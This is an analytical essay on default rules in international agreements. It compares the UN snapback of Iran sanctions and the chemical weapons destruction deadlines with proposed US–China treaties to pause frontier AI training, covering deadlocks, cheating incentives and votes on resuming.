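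Resolution 2231 avoided this by changing what the Council votes on. It endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, known as the JCPOA, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site, calls the mechanism for restoring the sanctions novel. It has four steps:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
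2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution, and no other member can override the veto. The complainant does not have to prove its case.

The mechanism also had a sunset clause. The American think tank FDD (2020) noted that nobody could use it after 2025. The mechanism expired on 18 October that year, so a country that wanted to bring back the sanctions had to submit a complaint roughly a month earlier or lose the power permanently.

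### Two attempts to use it

The United States was the first to try to start the process, in August 2020, although it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it had "a fixed right" to do so because the resolution named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council president took no action on the complaint. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government applied them.

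France, Germany and the UK, which were still in the deal, made the second attempt by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025. Russia and China replied that the notification had no legal effect, because the three countries had broken their own commitments and had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. Opponents had already raised the procedural objection in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, arguing that the process had to begin with a referral under the deal itself. According to a United Nations (2025) report, the three countries answered that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020.

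South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Four members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short and would have failed even without a veto, although the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes the mechanism as working through one. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, which was still 27 September in New York.

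JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) notes that the drafters designed the mechanism to prevent a veto, and it did. But states have applied the revived sanctions unevenly. The EU and the UK restored their measures within days, and Japan and Turkey froze Iranian assets. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and in October they joined Iran in declaring that the whole resolution had expired. Russia and China can also obstruct the committee that oversees the sanctions, because it works by consensus. A United Nations official told the Council that there had been no agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in the second half of 2025.

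The procedure was the same in 2020 and 2025, but many more governments accepted the 2025 complaint as valid. A snapback imposes a restriction without a vote, but countries can still dispute whether the country that started it had the right to do so.

### Chemical weapons deadlines without a default

The Chemical Weapons Convention set dates for destroying chemical weapons but no automatic penalty for missing them. It took effect on 29 April 1997, and countries had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. The members could extend the last deadline by at most five years, to 29 April 2012.

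Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, both received the full extension and still missed the final date. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60%. The members had expected the delays, and in December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let destruction continue under plans that each late country would write for itself, with regular reports and visits. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States in July 2023, more than 11 years late.

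Countries nevertheless destroyed virtually all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and the destruction was verified. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that a treaty can eliminate a dangerous technology. Part of the American delay came from local objections to burning nerve agents near people's homes, and a harsh penalty for the delay might have led to unsafe shortcuts.

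AI developers would have a weaker case for the same patience. The risk from chemical weapons fell during most of the delay, because a partly destroyed stockpile is less dangerous than a full one. If AI development continues while safeguards are overdue, the models become more capable.

### Three drafts for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete text of the three proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The second proposal, Plan A, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project describes what it would like governments to do. The third, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, is a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict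 access to the chips used for training.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is prohibited at first? | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Models above a shared capability ceiling | Training above a compute threshold, not yet chosen |
| What would permit more? | Agreement that superintelligence can be built safely | A joint decision to raise the ceiling | A new licence, on unstated conditions |
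| Who decides? | The US and China | The US and China | A national regulator or treaty body |
| What happens in a deadlock? | The ban stays | Not clearly specified | Not specified, but existing licences run out |
| Is there a time limit? | No | The scenario has a pause from 2035 to 2040 | No |

### The MIRI draft

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model in 2024. Sixteen high-end chips could complete 10²² operations in about a week. Any run above that size would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The draft also shifts the burden of proof, because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

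An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. The ban would stay in force if the two disagreed about relaxing it. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, there is no pause if the AI safety institutes cannot agree.

A deadlock can also weaken the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 81 times as many today. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but some progress would probably continue, and the limit would then have to be lowered. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either country could restore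 the old limit by doing nothing. The agreement could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries vote to reverse it.

The rule on inspections has a similar weakness. If the United States suspected a secret training site in China, it could ask for an explanation and receive one within five days. It could then request a surprise inspection, but the Council would have to approve that by consensus, so China could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. That is a safer default, but it is untested because no country has ever requested such an inspection.

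If the Council deadlocks over a violation, each country may still act alone. The draft allows "Protective Actions" against anyone about to build superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The ultimate default is therefore force, which is dangerous to rely on between nuclear powers.

The agreement has no end date, and MIRI thinks a halt might last for decades. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The United States or China seems unlikely to do this after deciding to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea abandoned the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

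### Plan A and the Compute Pause Button

Plan A allows much more development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries would first locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both could audit. Companies could then train models up to a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of top human geniuses and use those models to work on alignment. They would let development continue towards superintelligence once they were very certain that AI was aligned, perhaps around 2040.

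It is less clear how the two governments would reach these decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but contains no decision procedures. If both countries must agree to raise the ceiling, it presumably stays where it is when they disagree. Adding other voting members would not solve this, since China would object to being outvoted, as a comment on that critique points out.

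A default of stopping also does not help when officials make the wrong decision. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points to the scenario's own list of possible failures, in which monitoring works but people explain away the warnings. In some of them, regulators approve safety cases because they underestimate the risk, so the default never applies because there is no deadlock.

The Compute Pause Button would enforce its default through hardware. Under a scheme Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, each chip may perform only a fixed number of operations before its owner needs a new licence. An Nvidia H100 chip given a budget of 10²¹ operations would use it up in about 23 days at half its maximum speed. If the licensing body were deadlocked, the world's licensed chips would stop within a few weeks, without anyone ordering a halt.

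They would also stop serving customers, because the chip counts operations of every kind. Hospitals and businesses that depend on AI would then press for renewal, and the licensing body might well make it automatic, which the proposal allows under normal conditions. A better design would license training separately, but the chip would need a reliable way to distinguish training from ordinary use.

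### When the developers hold the vetoes

Under a snapback for AI, the United States and China could allow training up to some level, and either could file a complaint. Unless both voted within 30 days to continue, permission would lapse and training would stop in both countries. On paper, this is stronger than the Iran rule. The accused country would have a veto, but could use it only to keep the halt in place.

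The leading country would worry that its rival could file a false complaint whenever the leader was about to train a much stronger model. Requiring evidence would reduce this abuse but bring back arguments over whether the evidence was good enough. Making the complainant stop too discourages false complaints, although a country that is behind may be glad to have both sides stop for a few months.

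Carrying out the halt is harder. Sanctions on Iran still have some effect when Russia and China ignore them, because other countries can refuse to trade, but an AI halt between two leading developers fails if either one ignores it, since the other then has little reason to stay stopped. Iran also had no Security Council veto and a much smaller economy than the countries restoring the sanctions, and nobody has used a snapback against a permanent member of the Council.

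Each country would probably enforce an agreement to pause AI development by threatening to resume development itself, so a serious violation would end in a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a deal between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need only 8.6 months after a year of honest pausing, and 5.7 months after two years.

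The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time. If discovery took five months and a snapback procedure took another month, the leader would respond in time after one year but not after two. A treaty that fixed its response times at the start would therefore become less safe each year.

More monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but it costs money. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the deal out from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan's figures depend on illustrative payoffs, and Plan A's joint control of chip production could slow the growth in computing power. The figures still suggest that a long pause needs cheap and fast verification.

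Hardware could enforce the default without relying on either government's good faith. Scher and colleagues mention three options but leave them out of their draft: switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, chips that need regular approval from several countries, and keeping important equipment in a neutral country. Some of the technology may also not be ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues think engineers could introduce licensing through a software update within a year, but well-resourced attackers might defeat it, and the American and Chinese governments would be among the best resourced. Tamper-resistant chips would take several years of research.

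A country that is growing stronger has trouble making believable promises. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the argument that "a rising state cannot bind its future self", so a rival may prefer to act early. Hardware locks would reduce this problem if they worked, because the promise would no longer depend on what a future government wanted.

### Could a pause last forever?

The opposite worry is that a default pause would last too long. The LessWrong writer wolajacy and the policy analyst Anton Leicht have both argued that halted AI development would be hard to restart. One possible reason is that officials who approved a restart could be blamed for a disaster, while few people would blame them for a cure that nobody discovered. The companies and researchers who wanted to resume would also lose money and influence as the halt went on.

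The MIRI draft makes this more likely because either country can keep the ban in force. A country that expected to lose a renewed race might refuse to lift the ban even after researchers had solved the safety problem. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of successful alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work, which may never form because experts disagree so much about alignment.

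A long delay could also be dangerous. *Introducing Plan A* mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the threats that advanced AI might help to prevent. As safety research reduces the danger from AI, the case for waiting gets weaker while these other risks accumulate. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% with racing, 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% after 24, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48, so the fourth year removes less than one percentage point. But these figures assume that the danger ends once the first country safely reaches the most advanced level in the model. If the other country continues to run risks until it gets there too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

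The researcher Katja Grace replies that a permanent stop is unlikely. The history of arms control supports her. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports Plan A's own estimate that its deal has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant from year to year, the chance of failure during a five-year pause would be about 28%.

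Secret development also limits how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and estimates that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. After that, continuing the pause might let whichever side had cheated win. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the project considers a complete and permanent pause, "Plan S", as an alternative, but treaties do not last forever.

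At least for a deal between rivals, an early collapse therefore seems more likely than a pause that never ends. A pause could still last too long, and people could lose a great deal from ten years of unnecessary delay.

### Forcing a vote on whether to resume

A fixed end date would prevent an endless pause and limit the time a cheating follower has to catch up. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating at month 18.9 needs 6.9 months to catch up. If the pause ends at month 24, the leader resumes 5.1 months after the cheating starts and is still ahead, even if it never discovers the cheating. But a fixed date would also let development resume while the safety problem is unsolved, which a default-to-pause rule is supposed to prevent.

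The MIRI draft requires a review conference every three years, but the conference does not have to vote on anything. Whether a vote would help depends heavily on its default. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of wanting to lift the ban at any review, independently of each other. If both must agree to lift it, the ban has about a 32% chance of surviving four reviews, or 12 years. If both must instead agree to keep it, either country could end the ban by refusing to renew it, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

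A compromise would keep the ban as the default but guarantee that the vote takes place. Resolution 2231 did this by requiring the Council's president to propose a resolution if nobody else would. In an AI agreement, the head of the technical body could be required to propose a specific step every year, such as allowing training up to twice the current limit with certain safeguards. Each country would have to vote and publish its reasons. A government could keep refusing after its own scientists had accepted the safeguards, but its position would be harder to defend.

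The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also required its members to meet 25 years after it took effect and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and they have scheduled no vote on its duration since. An AI agreement that needs regular votes should not let its members end them at the first vote.

Small steps should be easier to agree on than a single decision to lift the whole ban. Plan A's moving ceiling has this advantage because the two countries could raise it slightly, study the new models and stop again if they found a problem. They would have to stop before the models became too capable to control, and each increase would need its own evidence of safety. Otherwise, a series of small permissions could end the pause without anyone deciding that ending it was safe.
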